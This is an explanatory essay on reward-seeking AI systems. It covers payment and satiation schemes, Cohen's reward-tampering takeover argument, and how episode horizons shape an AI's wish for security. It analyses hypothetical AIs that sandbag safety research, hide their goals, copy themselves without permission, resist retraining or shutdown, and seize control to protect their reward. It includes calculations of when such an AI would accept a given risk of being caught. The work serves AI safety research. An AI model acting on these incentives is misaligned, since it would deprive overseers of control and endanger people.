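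Being honest with the AI also complicates its training. Developers who want the AI to trust them may have to tell it when they are training it, and it might then behave differently in deployment. Mallen suggests using the same prompt in training and deployment, with a warning that the AI's work might end up in training. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* suggests that developers guarantee a score of at least 0.99 in such training and let the rest of the score depend on the work. Developers could also guarantee a score of 1 and train the model with a separate reward, but the model might then start to want that reward instead of the score.

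Satiation depends on the model carrying over good behaviour from training to deployment, and Redwood Research expects it to work less well if a company keeps training the model on its everyday work.

### Work that people cannot easily check

Payment might also make an AI more useful. An AI that works for a grader puts its effort where it thinks the grader will look. In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research calls the result "Potemkin work". A paper on AI safety might have tidy graphs and a confident summary but contain a flaw that reviewers would take weeks to find. This is less of a problem for research that makes AI more capable, because people can test whether performance improves.

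Mallen's satiation essay borrows a dog analogy from Lukas Finnveden. A hungry dog may obey a trainer who has food and is watching it. But if the dog is out of sight or has found spilled food, hunger makes it less likely to help. An AI doing safety research is often in the second situation, because people cannot tell how well it has done and it may be able to get its reward some other way.

For work like this, Mallen suggests raising the guaranteed payment and dropping the bonus, so that the AI doesn't need to guess what a grader will check. He imagines an AI that is 90% reward-seeking and 10% helpful, honest and harmless. Once paid, it would probably act much like a fully helpful AI, though it might not try as hard.

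If the other 10% is a desire for long-term power, Mallen thinks paying the AI is probably a bad idea. Payment would leave that desire driving the AI's behavior, and the AI might deliberately do poor safety research. It would still be more afraid of getting caught than a full schemer would be, because its reward-seeking part would have a payment to lose. An AI that wanted only reward would have no reason to do good work without a bonus.

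Developers would find it hard to tell which of these AIs they had, or whether payment had improved its work, because they can't easily grade the results. Mallen argues that if payment does no harm on tasks developers can grade, there is little reason to expect harm on the others, unless the AI underperforms on purpose where nobody can tell. An AI with hidden goals might do that. Payment also can't give an AI skills it lacks, and some AIs may do poor safety research simply because they got too little feedback on it in training.

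Developers could instead keep the bonus but base it on later results, such as whether a safety method still works after a year. An AI that cares only about its current episode would not wait that long, so Redwood Research suggests scoring it now with a chain of short-term forecasts that leads to the long-term result. Long-term incentives might make the AI easier for outsiders to influence with promises of later reward, and gaming a long-term measure could do more damage, so Mallen would not make most incentives long-term.

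### Wants that the AI keeps to itself

The choice test can reveal only wants that an AI is willing to act on in front of its developers. Mallen thinks finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest obstacle to his proposal. An AI whose wants were all easy to satisfy, and which trusted its developers to satisfy them, would benefit from naming them. But an AI might expect its developers to disapprove or give it less responsibility if it named its wants, and such an expectation may have influenced Claude's denials in Mallen's trial. An AI's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its wants either. OpenAI notes in a post on measuring reward-seeking that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that its written reasoning often does not match what it does.

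Mallen replies that the test depends on choices with real rewards, so the AI does not have to understand or describe its own motives. This helps with an AI that lacks self-knowledge, but a schemer could accept the 0.996 every time and appear content. Mallen acknowledges that the procedure does not protect against ambitious motives that an AI chooses to hide.

Payment could encourage some AIs to be open about their motives. Mallen proposes "honest tests", in which developers give an AI real control over its weights and training inside an isolated container. An AI that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it. But Redwood Research warns that if developers remove every AI that reveals itself this way, they may be left with equally misaligned AIs that did not believe the test or that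 wanted to be deployed.

If rewarding AIs for cooperation works, people will also see less misbehaviour. Researchers would have fewer real cases to learn from, and it would be harder to convince the public that continued AI development is risky. Mallen considers this a significant downside but does not think it outweighs the benefits of rewarding early AIs. He would not recommend increasing near-term risk to produce examples of misbehaviour.

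A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, raised a similar objection. If payment prevents "warning shots", the reader asked, will an AI rebel only when nobody can stop it? One reply was that an AI could provide compelling evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, which would have a similar effect to a warning shot without the damage. This would work best if people could check the evidence themselves, because an AI that earns money or reward by confessing has an incentive to make something up, and the public might take a paid confession less seriously than an attack.

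Developers could also become complacent. They might notice strange behaviour in an audit, find a payment that seems to explain it, and stop investigating. If they had already accepted many odd but harmless wants, an AI with worse intentions could pass off its preparations as another harmless want. Mallen suggests developers might satisfy only wants that people can understand.

Developers may be unable to test other wants in the usual way, even if the AI is open about them. They can offer an AI a reward of 0.9 on one task and 0.999 on the next, then compare its choices. They can't vary the offer this way if every copy wants the company to store the model's weights permanently, because the company will either store them or not. The company could ask the AI what it would accept or offer it hypothetical choices, but then it would have to rely on the AI's word.

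Mallen suggests two possible ways around this. Developers could alter the weights slightly for each task, so that each task had its own version to preserve. If the AI trusted them enough, they could instead raise or lower the probability of permanent storage by small, stated amounts. Storing the weights costs little each year, but a company that promises to store them permanently must keep paying indefinitely.

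## Why might a cheap reward need permanent protection?

A company that promises to store a model's weights forever has to guard them against anything that might destroy them. An AI that wants its reward every year has a similar reason to guard against anything that might stop the payments, including the people who make them. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, that this incentive could lead a very capable AI to take over the world. Cohen explained the paper's six assumptions on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

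### A camera pointed at a number

Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a computer program reads the digits, and an AI receives the result as its reward. The designers hope that the AI will improve the world to raise the number. The box is always right, so the AI can't exploit a faulty grader, but it could interfere with the camera, the computer or the wire between them.

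The AI's past rewards fit two explanations equally well. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two numbers have always matched because nothing has come between the box and the camera. The AI could find out which explanation is right by holding a sheet of paper marked "1" in front of the lens, and it would then receive a 1 however bad the world was.

The first four assumptions lead the AI to run this test. It must be at least as good as a person at guessing where its reward comes from. Cohen argues that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another needs this ability, because it has to work out early in each game what scores points. The AI must also plan rationally and recognise when information is worth having. If it had only five rewards left to earn and thought one explanation a billion times likelier than the other, it wouldn't run the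 test. It must not start out overwhelmingly convinced that only the box counts, and the test must sacrifice little reward. If all four assumptions hold, the AI learns from the test that its reward is the camera's number.

The last two assumptions are that the AI has some way to take control and that it can beat the people who try to stop it. Its best plan is then to take over and use every available resource to keep the camera seeing a 1. One of the hosts of Hear This Idea suggested that the AI might settle for sealing off the room and holding up pieces of paper. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" Overwriting the number in its own memory wouldn't be enough either, because people would notice and might shut the AI down the next day.

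An earlier paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), applies similar reasoning to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximiser that considers every computable explanation of its experience. One such explanation is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that is true, AIXI will come to believe it, and if some plan would let it take over and control the key, AIXI will find the plan and carry it out. The paper also describes an exception, an agent that cares only about the current episode and stays in a sealed room with its operator until the episode ends, so nothing it did to the outside world could affect its reward in time.

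### Which assumptions apply to a reward-seeker?

The other host thought the chance that somebody would interrupt the reward mattered more to the argument than the confusion between box and camera. Cohen agreed that an AI loyal to the box might also seek power to make sure the world stayed good, although by assumption that would be good behaviour.

The first four assumptions explain how an AI comes to care about its reward signal, which a reward-seeker already does. For a reward-seeker, the argument depends on whether the AI cares about the distant future, could take control, and wants as much certainty as it can get. But the first four assumptions still affect how likely we are to face such an AI.

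Cohen accepts that the assumption about the AI's initial beliefs would fail for a chess program, because "I am rewarded when I win" is a far simpler idea than "a computer on planet Earth is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it records a win". The second kind of idea adds little complexity for a system that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work. Trainers could try to rule out that idea by showing the AI the paper trick and pressing a button to mark that reward as invalid. The AI could then conclude that the camera's number counts except when someone presses the button. Cohen would like researchers to study whether enough of these complications could make an AI dismiss the camera explanation.

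A language model may start out favouring the intended explanation more than Cohen's agent does, because it has read a great deal about what grades are for. But the late o3 checkpoint studied by Højmark and colleagues mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted something else.

Cohen also answers Turner's argument that a model can learn to earn reward without wanting it. He doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. In a new situation, the agent has to treat some observation, such as a game's score or a user's praise, as evidence of what it should be doing, and some physical process has to produce that observation. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pay attention to such signals, but a weaker reason to expect them to value the signals themselves. A driver watches the fuel gauge but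 doesn't care what it reads once the car will never be driven again. Cohen would probably reply that the driver is already sure that fuel is what matters, and ask what in an AI's training would make it equally sure.

### Would the AI always beat people?

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a machine could always win. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time a player continues, but each player does better by stopping just before the other would. According to standard theory, the player with the last turn should stop, so the other player should stop one turn earlier, and so on back to the first turn. In experiments with long games, people mostly continue at first and earn more than they would by stopping immediately.

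A machine that nearly always stopped on the first turn would therefore do worse than an average person. If it often continued, an opponent who had read its code could work out the best time to stop, and so earn more than the machine. Ismail concludes that no machine can be superhuman at every game if people act rationally, can read its strategy, and can keep it from predicting theirs.

Ismail notes that the result fails without these conditions, and they probably wouldn't hold against an advanced AI. Developers can't read a large model's plans directly from its weights, and a model trained on human writing can often predict what people will do. His definition of superhuman also requires that people never outperform the machine at any game, whereas an AI trying to secure its reward might only need to win once. The proof still suggests a practical precaution, which is for developers to run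 copies of the AI to learn how it behaves while keeping their security plans away from it.

### How long would the reward last?

Suppose that in each year there is the same chance h that the reward stops for good. The probability that it is still coming after T years is

P(T) = (1 − h)ᵀ

and the expected number of years for which the AI receives it is

(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + … = (1 − h)/h ≈ 1/h

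when h is small. The reward each year is the same 1 in every row of this table, and it costs the same to write.

| Yearly chance of loss | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | about 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 10,000 years |

Halving the yearly risk of losing the reward roughly doubles how long the reward can be expected to last. Going from 1% to 0.5% adds about 100 years, while going from 0.01% to 0.005% adds about 10,000. An AI that wants as many years of reward as possible therefore gains more from each successive halving. An AI that only wants the reward to last a century gains less each time. Going from 1% to 0.5% raises the chance that the reward lasts that long from 37% to 61%, but going from 0.01% to 0.005% only raises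 it from 99.0% to 99.5%.

If the AI wants the reward to last forever, no constant risk above zero is low enough, because at any constant annual risk h, the chance of the reward lasting T years shrinks towards zero as T grows. The risk would have to keep falling, so someone would have to keep improving even a very good vault. If the risk began at 0.01% a year and halved every century, the reward would have about a 98% chance of never stopping. If it began at 1% and fell at the same rate, the chance would be about 13%.

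Cohen's own example, in the Hear This Idea interview, involves much smaller risks. He says that an AI would act to raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. This reduces the chance of failure by nine in ten million. Even if each failure would have cost the AI the whole million years, the improvement is worth

(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁷) × 1,000,000 = 0.9 years of reward

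which is less than one year in a million. An AI that cared about nothing except the total would still take it.

### Why a limit on reward doesn't limit the wish for certainty

An AI can be unable to get any more out of a larger reward and still want to be surer of the reward it has. Suppose it values the maximum reward at 1 and no reward at 0, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. A probability p of the maximum is then worth

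p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the AI gains 0.009, even though the reward has not changed. It gains something from every further increase until p reaches 1, which may never happen.

*Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes his example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it appears to have made them, the AI can still become more certain that there are ten, perhaps by counting them again or building better instruments to inspect them. It would gain nothing by stopping, so even this small goal could lead it to use up resources that people need.

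An AI whose reward is limited each year may also want an unlimited total over time. If its reward can't go above 1 in any year, it can still get up to 1,000 over a thousand years and 10,000 over ten thousand. It may have no use for a reward of 2 this year but still want a reward of 1 in another year.

To make the AI content with 99% certainty, we would have to put the limit on probability itself. For example, it could value a chance p of lasting reward according to

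V(p) = min(p, 0.99)

and gain nothing from raising p any further. This is a different kind of preference from the one above, and no limit on the value of the reward will produce it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that sensible minds would be built to accept what is good enough, citing the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people do this instead of finding the best option. Another replies that people have messy, evolved minds, and that a designer could give an AI a single quantity to maximise. But developers don't write a trained model's goals by hand, so neither comment tells us which preference training would produce.

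An AI that is content with 99% certainty of keeping its reward may still be hard to satisfy if it wants that certainty over a long period. The yearly risk of losing the reward can be 1% if the period is one year, but it has to be about 0.01% for a century and about 0.0001% for 10,000 years.

A contented AI might not leave people in control. If keeping its agreement gave it a 99% chance of getting its reward and seizing the data centre gave it a 99.9% chance, it would rank the two equally. It would need some other reason to choose the agreement, such as a slight concern for people or a dislike of unnecessary effort.

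One reader of the guide proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The reader argued that an AI that could understand the first part could also understand the second. But the guide already includes Bostrom's response to a similar point: an AI may know exactly what people meant and still pursue a different goal.

### When protection is itself a risk

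An AI that only wants reward might never be put off by the energy it takes to guard that reward. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says it is unclear how anyone would build a dislike of spending energy into an agent that simply maximises reward. People mind spending energy because they want it for other things, such as growing food. A pure reward-seeker would mind only if the same energy could protect its reward better in some other way.

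The chance of losing the reward in the attempt is a better reason to hold back. Suppose the AI could copy itself to a second data centre without permission. With probability q, people catch it and end its reward for good. Otherwise, the copy reduces the yearly risk from h to a smaller h′. An AI that wants as many expected years as possible should do it if

(1 − q)/h′ > 1/h, or q < 1 − h′/h

If the copy would cut the yearly risk to a tenth, this AI would accept nearly a 90% chance of immediate loss. This holds whether it expects 100 years of reward or 10,000, because only the ratio of the yearly risks with and without the copy matters.

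An AI that only wants the reward to last a century should copy itself if

(1 − q)(1 − h′)¹⁰⁰ > (1 − h)¹⁰⁰

If the copy would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, this AI would accept up to about a 60% chance of getting caught. If it would cut the risk from 0.01% to 0.001%, the AI would accept less than a 1% chance. Developers can therefore give this AI a strong reason not to risk getting caught by making its reward fairly safe. This would not have the same effect on the AI that counts every year equally, as long as that AI could still cut the remaining risk by the same proportion. An AI that gives less weight to later years would behave more like the AI with a century in mind.

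A low risk of losing the reward can lead other kinds of AI to cooperate too. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI whose satisfaction is proportional to its resources and which has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it loyal, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. An AI that already had a 99% chance of receiving a century's reward, and wanted nothing else, would be foolish to take the same gamble.

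These comparisons also help explain why the argument for permanent protection matters less for a weak AI. Redwood Research mainly considers satiation for an AI that can't yet plausibly disempower its developers. For this AI, q would be close to 1, and even a desire for endless reward would give it little reason to attempt a takeover. Cohen also thinks that an AI that misbehaved without taking over would probably get itself shut down, which would make misbehaving a poor way to earn long-term reward.

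He also expects an AI to become more cautious about actions that nobody has tried once it is at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of maximal reward forever, because something might go wrong. The AI might then refuse to take apart its own computer for much the same reason that people don't operate on their own brains. This caution would be of little help to us if the AI had become that sure by taking over.

Caution might help more if the AI had it from the start. Cohen designed a pessimistic agent that considers many models of the world consistent with its experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. If it considers enough models, at least one will predict a bad outcome for any radically new plan, so the agent avoids such plans. Some models might also predict that developers will stop paying. A long record of reliable payment would presumably make those models less plausible,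 while the AI would have no similar record showing that a takeover would go well.

### Which threats could people remove?

A yearly risk of 1% might combine many smaller ones. When the separate risks are small, we can roughly add them together. For people who want to keep control, it helps to separate the accidents that could end the reward from their own decisions to end it:

h ≈ a + c

Here a covers accidents and other events that people don't choose, and c is the chance that the people in charge decide to stop.

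People can reduce many of the accidental risks without giving up any power. A fire in one data centre need not matter if others hold copies of the weights and the reward program. If three sites each had an independent 1% chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. Developers can protect against bankruptcy by setting money aside and arranging for another organisation to take over the payments. They already want good security against thieves and saboteurs. Cohen's comet threatens people as well as the camera, so people and the AI would both gain from a way to deflect it.

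War is harder to protect against. Widely separated sites would help, but their risks are not fully independent, because one war could damage all of them. People could also reduce the chance of war by making peace, which they have good reason to do anyway, but they can't rule war out.

Developers can retrain an AI without ending its reward if they keep an untouched copy of the old weights and go on rewarding that copy. They can also shut the AI down without ending the reward if it only wants a stored number to stay high. But an AI that wants to be running when it receives its reward would have to be run, not just stored, and an AI that wants the reward to go to its working copy would object to having that copy replaced. People could promise not to retrain or shut down the working copy, but they would then lose two of their main ways to correct it.

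A change of policy is the only threat to the reward that people can't completely remove without giving up power. Contracts or laws could make it less likely, but people who can rewrite or repeal them can still end the reward, and may have good reason to, for example if the AI has become dangerous. If c is the yearly chance of such a change, the reward's expected duration is at most about 1/c years, even with every accident eliminated. If c is 0.1%, that is about 1,000 years, with a 90% chance of lasting a century. To raise that chance to 99%, people would have to lower c to about 0.01% and keep it there under every government and company that might control the AI during the century.

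By taking over, the AI could reduce c to nearly zero, but it would lose the people who repair power lines, make computer chips and put out fires. If its yearly risk of accidents without people were a′, taking over would make the reward safer only when

a′ < a + c

even if the takeover was certain to succeed. For an AI that depended on human workers, a′ might be very high. It would fall as machines learned to do more of the work, and people would lose some of their protection. If takeover does eventually become the most reliable way to secure a cheap reward, as Redwood Research expects, the timing will depend partly on how well an AI could run the physical economy by itself.

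### Does a use for power lead an AI to take it?

Cohen's agent doesn't need any desire to dominate. It wants a number to stay high, and people matter to it because they might lower that number. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects to broader arguments about power-seeking AI. He thinks that people who fear an AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and he points out that being clever is not the same as wanting something. His point would be reassuring here too if we had reason to think that the AI wanted nothing that people could take away.

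Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts that power would help agents with many different goals, but questions how much follows from this. An agent might have a use for power but not pursue it, or might pursue some power without permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad, a philosopher, says that money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

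A similar scruple could stop an AI that mainly wanted reward. Suppose it values a lasting reward at 1 and would give up 0.001 of that value to avoid disempowering people. If it is already 99.99% sure of the reward, taking over could gain it at most 0.0001, so it would leave people in control. If it were only 37% sure, it could gain up to 0.63, far more than it would give up for people's sake. In Cohen's example, where the probability of reward rises from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, even a tiny concern for people could outweigh the benefit. But this depends on the reward having a limited total value. If an AI valued every extra year of reward equally, enough extra years could always outweigh a fixed concern for people.

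Thorstad also objects that many theorems assume almost nothing about what an AI's designers will choose. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that with so few assumptions, only a handful of aims are likely to be common to many agents: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Thorstad notes that none of these amounts to seeking power over humanity. For a reward-seeker, though, leaving less to chance could mean removing anything that might interrupt its reward. Whether that leads to a takeover depends on how much of the remaining uncertainty comes from people, and on how risky it would be to remove them.

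The theorems often describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but have the simple motives of a basic reinforcement learning program, which Thorstad calls the "wise fool" problem. Like Turner, he warns against assuming that an AI will pursue the reward used to train it, and he thinks a very capable AI would probably have much more complex internal processes. This is a good reason not to assume that language models will behave like AIXI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that an AI would seek permanent security if it did want endless reward and cared about little else.

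Thorstad adds that AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments, so we can't assume that a more capable AI would fail to see that disempowering people is wrong. He treats whether it would care as a separate question. Cohen's AI could understand that the box was supposed to measure how good the world is and still cover the camera.

Finally, Thorstad asks whether simple technical fixes would prevent a threat. Cohen thinks designers could avoid this one, for instance by building pessimistic agents or agents that imitate people. His argument also requires reinforcement learning agents that plan very far ahead, and he says it is uncertain whether anyone will build them.

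## How far ahead does a reward-seeker care?

Cohen's argument depends on the AI planning very far ahead, and a reward-seeker might not. It might want reward for its own sake and lose interest in the world as soon as the current task has a score. How much protection it would want depends on which rewards it counts as its own. These could range from the reward for a single action to all the reward every copy of the model will ever receive.

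### A single action

Redwood Research describes an AI that cares only about the return on its current action, meaning the rewards that follow it. If a task gives a single reward at the end, every action has the same return. This AI would then write the same date-sorting function as an AI that cared about the whole episode, and the two would be indistinguishable in training on such tasks.

The two differ when training treats actions separately. Developers could cause this deliberately with MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which trains each action on a person's judgment of whether it is a good thing to do (Filan, 2025, interviewing David Lindner of Google DeepMind). Redwood Research suggests that developers could later switch off the approval score, so that the AI would work towards the final result like any other AI. It also warns that MONA might produce a jumble of habits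 instead of an AI that cares about single actions.

To satisfy this AI, developers only need to guarantee the score that its current action leads to. The AI could hardly take over the world with one action, whether that is a word or a computer command. It would need to continue the plan at later steps, and at each step it would prefer to leave the risk of getting caught to the other steps. Once it gained control of the reward, it would also have no selfish reason to reward earlier steps. Redwood Research takes little comfort from this, because rewarding earlier steps would take almost no resources and a slight inclination to do so would be enough.

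### The current episode

Most writing about reward-seekers concerns an AI that wants reward on the current episode. The guarantee of its reward has to last only until developers record the score or, if the AI wants the training update itself, until they apply it. If the payments have a 1% chance of ending in any given year, the chance that they end during a particular hour is about one in a million. A policy change months away doesn't matter to this AI, and a takeover that needs a week would come too late to affect its reward.

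The agent that Cohen and colleagues designed relies on this, but it operates in a sealed room, unlike a coding model with internet access. Even in the sealed room, they show only that the agent eventually learns that outside events can't change its reward, and this result needs an extra assumption.

The answer then depends on how long an episode lasts. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that in language-model training, an episode ends when the model marks its response as finished. The model's own behaviour therefore determines the length. Developers can impose a limit. ThinkPrune, for example, gives no reward to any response that runs past a cutoff, and it lowers the cutoff as training goes on. Without such a limit, an AI that needed more time to interfere with its reward might drag out the task.

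Redwood Research thinks an AI that receives its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to be able to disempower people before then. An AI that regards its whole deployment as one episode has much more time to do so. Carlsmith considers month-long episodes, and notes that a reward-seeker would then have a reason to join any attempt to seize the reward process if doing so would increase its reward within the month. The attempt would only need to keep control of the grader until the score was recorded, not defeat humanity.

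Developers can shorten the episode by dividing up the work. In its essay on the risks from fitness-seekers, Redwood Research contrasts telling an AI to "advance the frontier of AI capabilities" with giving many separate AIs small tasks, such as making one part of training more efficient on a fixed budget. The separate AIs would probably coordinate less well, for much the same reasons large bureaucracies are inefficient.

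### When separate episodes are not separate

Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The second can be longer than the first, so he warns developers who call each conversation an episode against assuming that the model has no reason to think past the end of the conversation.

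Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using very simple learning programs that played a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. In each round a program could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point in that round and raised it by one point in the next. The researchers set the programs to learn only from the current round's reward, so the programs should have defected every time.

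Programs that used a standard training method did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners then cooperated, giving up reward in one round to get more in the next. With another method, Q-learning, three of five runs settled into cooperating 80 to 90% of the time even without a population. Q-learning values an action at the average reward that has come with it. A program that usually cooperates has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the reward produced by that earlier sacrifice is credited to cooperating in the current round.

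Krueger and colleagues partly fixed this by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the game, so that no learner received the later rewards of its own earlier actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma consisted of one adjustable number, so the experiment is evidence about training methods but provides very little evidence about what a language model would want. It does show that a developer can try to train a short-sighted AI and get one that acts with the future in mind. AI companies also compare models and keep the best, though Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than the updates to the weights.

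### Every copy of the model

An AI might count any reward as its own if it goes to a model with the same weights. Developers would then have to guarantee the score for every copy they run, now and later, and find out what the AI counts as a copy. Retraining changes the weights, for example, and the AI may or may not care about the resulting model. Whether developers can satisfy the AI also depends on how it combines the copies' rewards. If it wants every running copy to have a full score, they can satisfy it even if they run only a few copies. No amount of reward would be enough for an AI that wants the largest possible total, because developers could always run one more copy.

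This AI could carry out a takeover that lasts months, because each copy that finishes its own task can leave useful work for the next. It also has a reason to hide the plan, because all of its later copies lose their reward if developers withdraw the model. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident risked their own results to help others. An AI of this kind might do the same, but those agents may simply have learned to cooperate.

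### Influence in deployment

An influence-seeker, as Redwood Research uses the term, wants its own patterns of thought to keep determining how the company's AI behaves, and it will give up reward to keep that influence. A guarantee for this AI would have to rule out retraining or replacement. Redwood Research expects it to care about the period over which developers choose between models, such as the current round of training or the length of a deployment. Caring about influence decades from now would be more typical of a schemer.

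A deployment of several months might be long enough for a very capable AI to take over. An influence-seeker that did so would be completely secure, since nobody could then replace it. A limited time horizon therefore protects people much less in such a deployment than with an AI whose episode ends in an hour.

### What security is worth to an impatient AI

An AI may also care about later rewards but care less about them the further off they are. Suppose it receives one unit of reward now and one in each following year, and multiplies the value of a reward by d for every year it has to wait. If there is a chance h each year that the payments stop for good, the whole stream is worth

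V = 1 + d(1 − h) + d²(1 − h)² + … = 1 / (1 − d(1 − h))

The table shows what the AI would gain if somebody removed a yearly risk of 1%.

| Yearly discount factor d | Weight of a reward 100 years away | Value with a 1% risk | Value with no risk | Gain from removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 9.2 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 37% | 50 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 91 | 1,000 | 999% |

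Perfect security raises the value of a stream of payments by a proportion dh / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor and h is the risk of losing the stream in each period. If h is 1% and d is 0.9, it adds less than one unit to a stream worth about nine. If d is 0.999, it makes the same payments eleven times as valuable. The value of the tungsten cube proposed in *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* is discounted by about 21% a year, so removing a 1% annual risk would add only about 4% to it.

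An AI like this won't give up much for more security once the yearly risk is well below its discount rate. If developers reduced the risk from 1% to 0.01%, the most patient AI in the table would have a reward stream worth 909 and could gain only 10% more from further security. For an AI that doesn't discount, further security stays valuable at any level of risk, as the earlier survival figures showed.

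### Which horizon does training favour?

The discount in the training formula counts steps in a task, so we can't infer from it how an AI would weigh one year against the next. Training can't directly shape this either. In Carlsmith's example, a training run lasts from January to July, so no update can depend on anything that happens more than six months after an action. An AI with a d of 0.9 gives a reward six months away about 95% of its full weight, and an AI with a d of 0.999 gives it 99.95%. Over a task that takes an hour, the difference is too small to affect what either AI does. Two models could therefore get the same scores throughout training and want very different amounts of protection afterwards.

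Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. It could come to want as many coins as possible in the next ten minutes or as many as possible for all time, and it might earn the same reward with either goal. It might earn more with the second if that goal is simpler and leaves the AI more capacity for finding coins. He compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens a trillion years from now.

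A language model may also start with an idea of itself that includes all its copies. Much of its training text about AI uses one name for all the copies of a model, and developers often train it to have one consistent character. When it first thinks about "my reward" during reinforcement learning, it might mean the reward of every copy.

Training can correct this if one episode affects another. Suppose a model copies the stored answers in the date-sorting task, and developers then ask it in a separate episode, with a separate score, whether it cheated. An AI that wants reward only on the current episode confesses and collects the reward for honesty. An AI that wants reward for all its copies might keep quiet, because a confession would lead developers to fix the test. Keeping quiet would lose it reward, and the training update would weaken whatever made it do so. But an AI that looked far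 enough ahead might confess to avoid that update, and training would then leave its long-term goal unchanged.

Developers' checks may select for AIs that care about reward beyond the current episode. An AI that cares only about the current episode has little reason to worry about getting caught later, so developers are more likely to notice and remove it.

Longer episodes probably have a similar effect. Carlsmith thinks they make goals beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, because the AI gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences. He also has a "very hazy" intuition that an AI trained to care about a month is more likely to come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes. He can't justify this intuition, since five minutes doesn't seem a much simpler idea than a month.

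If developers want an AI to increase a company's profits over a year, they can't wait a year to score each decision. They may instead reward decisions that look likely to raise profits. This could teach the AI to care about results long after the episode, and developers would find it hard to control which results. A plan that will make the company successful in three years may look the same today as one that will do so while harming everyone else.

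Some companies may keep training a model on its everyday work. Scoring it frequently would tie its behaviour more closely to current reward and leave less room for other goals. But it could also have the opposite effect. Redwood Research points out that if training credits each action with its estimated contribution to the whole deployment, the AI may come to see the deployment as one very long episode and cooperate with itself throughout.

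The case for a short horizon seems somewhat stronger for models trained mainly on short tasks, because nothing rewards them for looking further ahead and interactions between episodes can penalise it. This case weakens as developers move to training on longer projects.

### What does the AI want when nobody computes a reward?

A model without this further training may be deployed only on tasks that nobody scores. OpenAI counts a monitor in deployment as a possible grader, alongside a reward model in training and a scoring program in a test, so a reward-seeker might start trying to please the monitor. But training did not have to determine what the AI should do if it concluded that there was no grader.

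Redwood Research distinguishes two ways an AI might respond as it becomes more confident that training is over. It might keep doing what would score well in training, however unlikely it thinks it is that it is still being trained. Or it might give its desire for reward less weight. Suppose 98% of an AI's motivation is a desire for reward and 2% is a desire for long-term power, and it sees a 1% chance that it is in training. The first kind of AI would still act almost entirely on the desire for reward. In the second kind, the weight of that desire would fall to 0.98%, less than half that of the desire for power. If the other 2% were a desire to be helpful instead, giving reward less weight would make the AI safer.

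An AI that sometimes slacks off in training because it wrongly thinks training has finished will score lower than one that never slacks off. Training therefore favours the AI that never slacks off, but perhaps not by much, because an AI in training may never see evidence that training is over as strong as what it will see in deployment, for example when its own work has visibly transformed the company around it.

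A payment scheme could remove some of this confusion. If developers record a score for each piece of deployed work, the AI has a real reward to want, whether or not anyone trains on it. This would help with an AI that wants the recorded score, but not with one that wants an update to the deployed weights. It would also bring back the question of how many future scores the AI cares about.

### How short-term motives could give way

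Even an AI that begins deployment with a short horizon may not keep it. In Redwood Research's essay on risk, Mallen argues that the change could start with one copy of a model adopting an ambitious long-term goal. This could happen by chance, because someone gave it a very ambitious task, or because it covered up a mistake and then had to hide the cover-up. The AI might also have noticed that reward no longer made sense and started to think about what it wanted instead, with unpredictable results.

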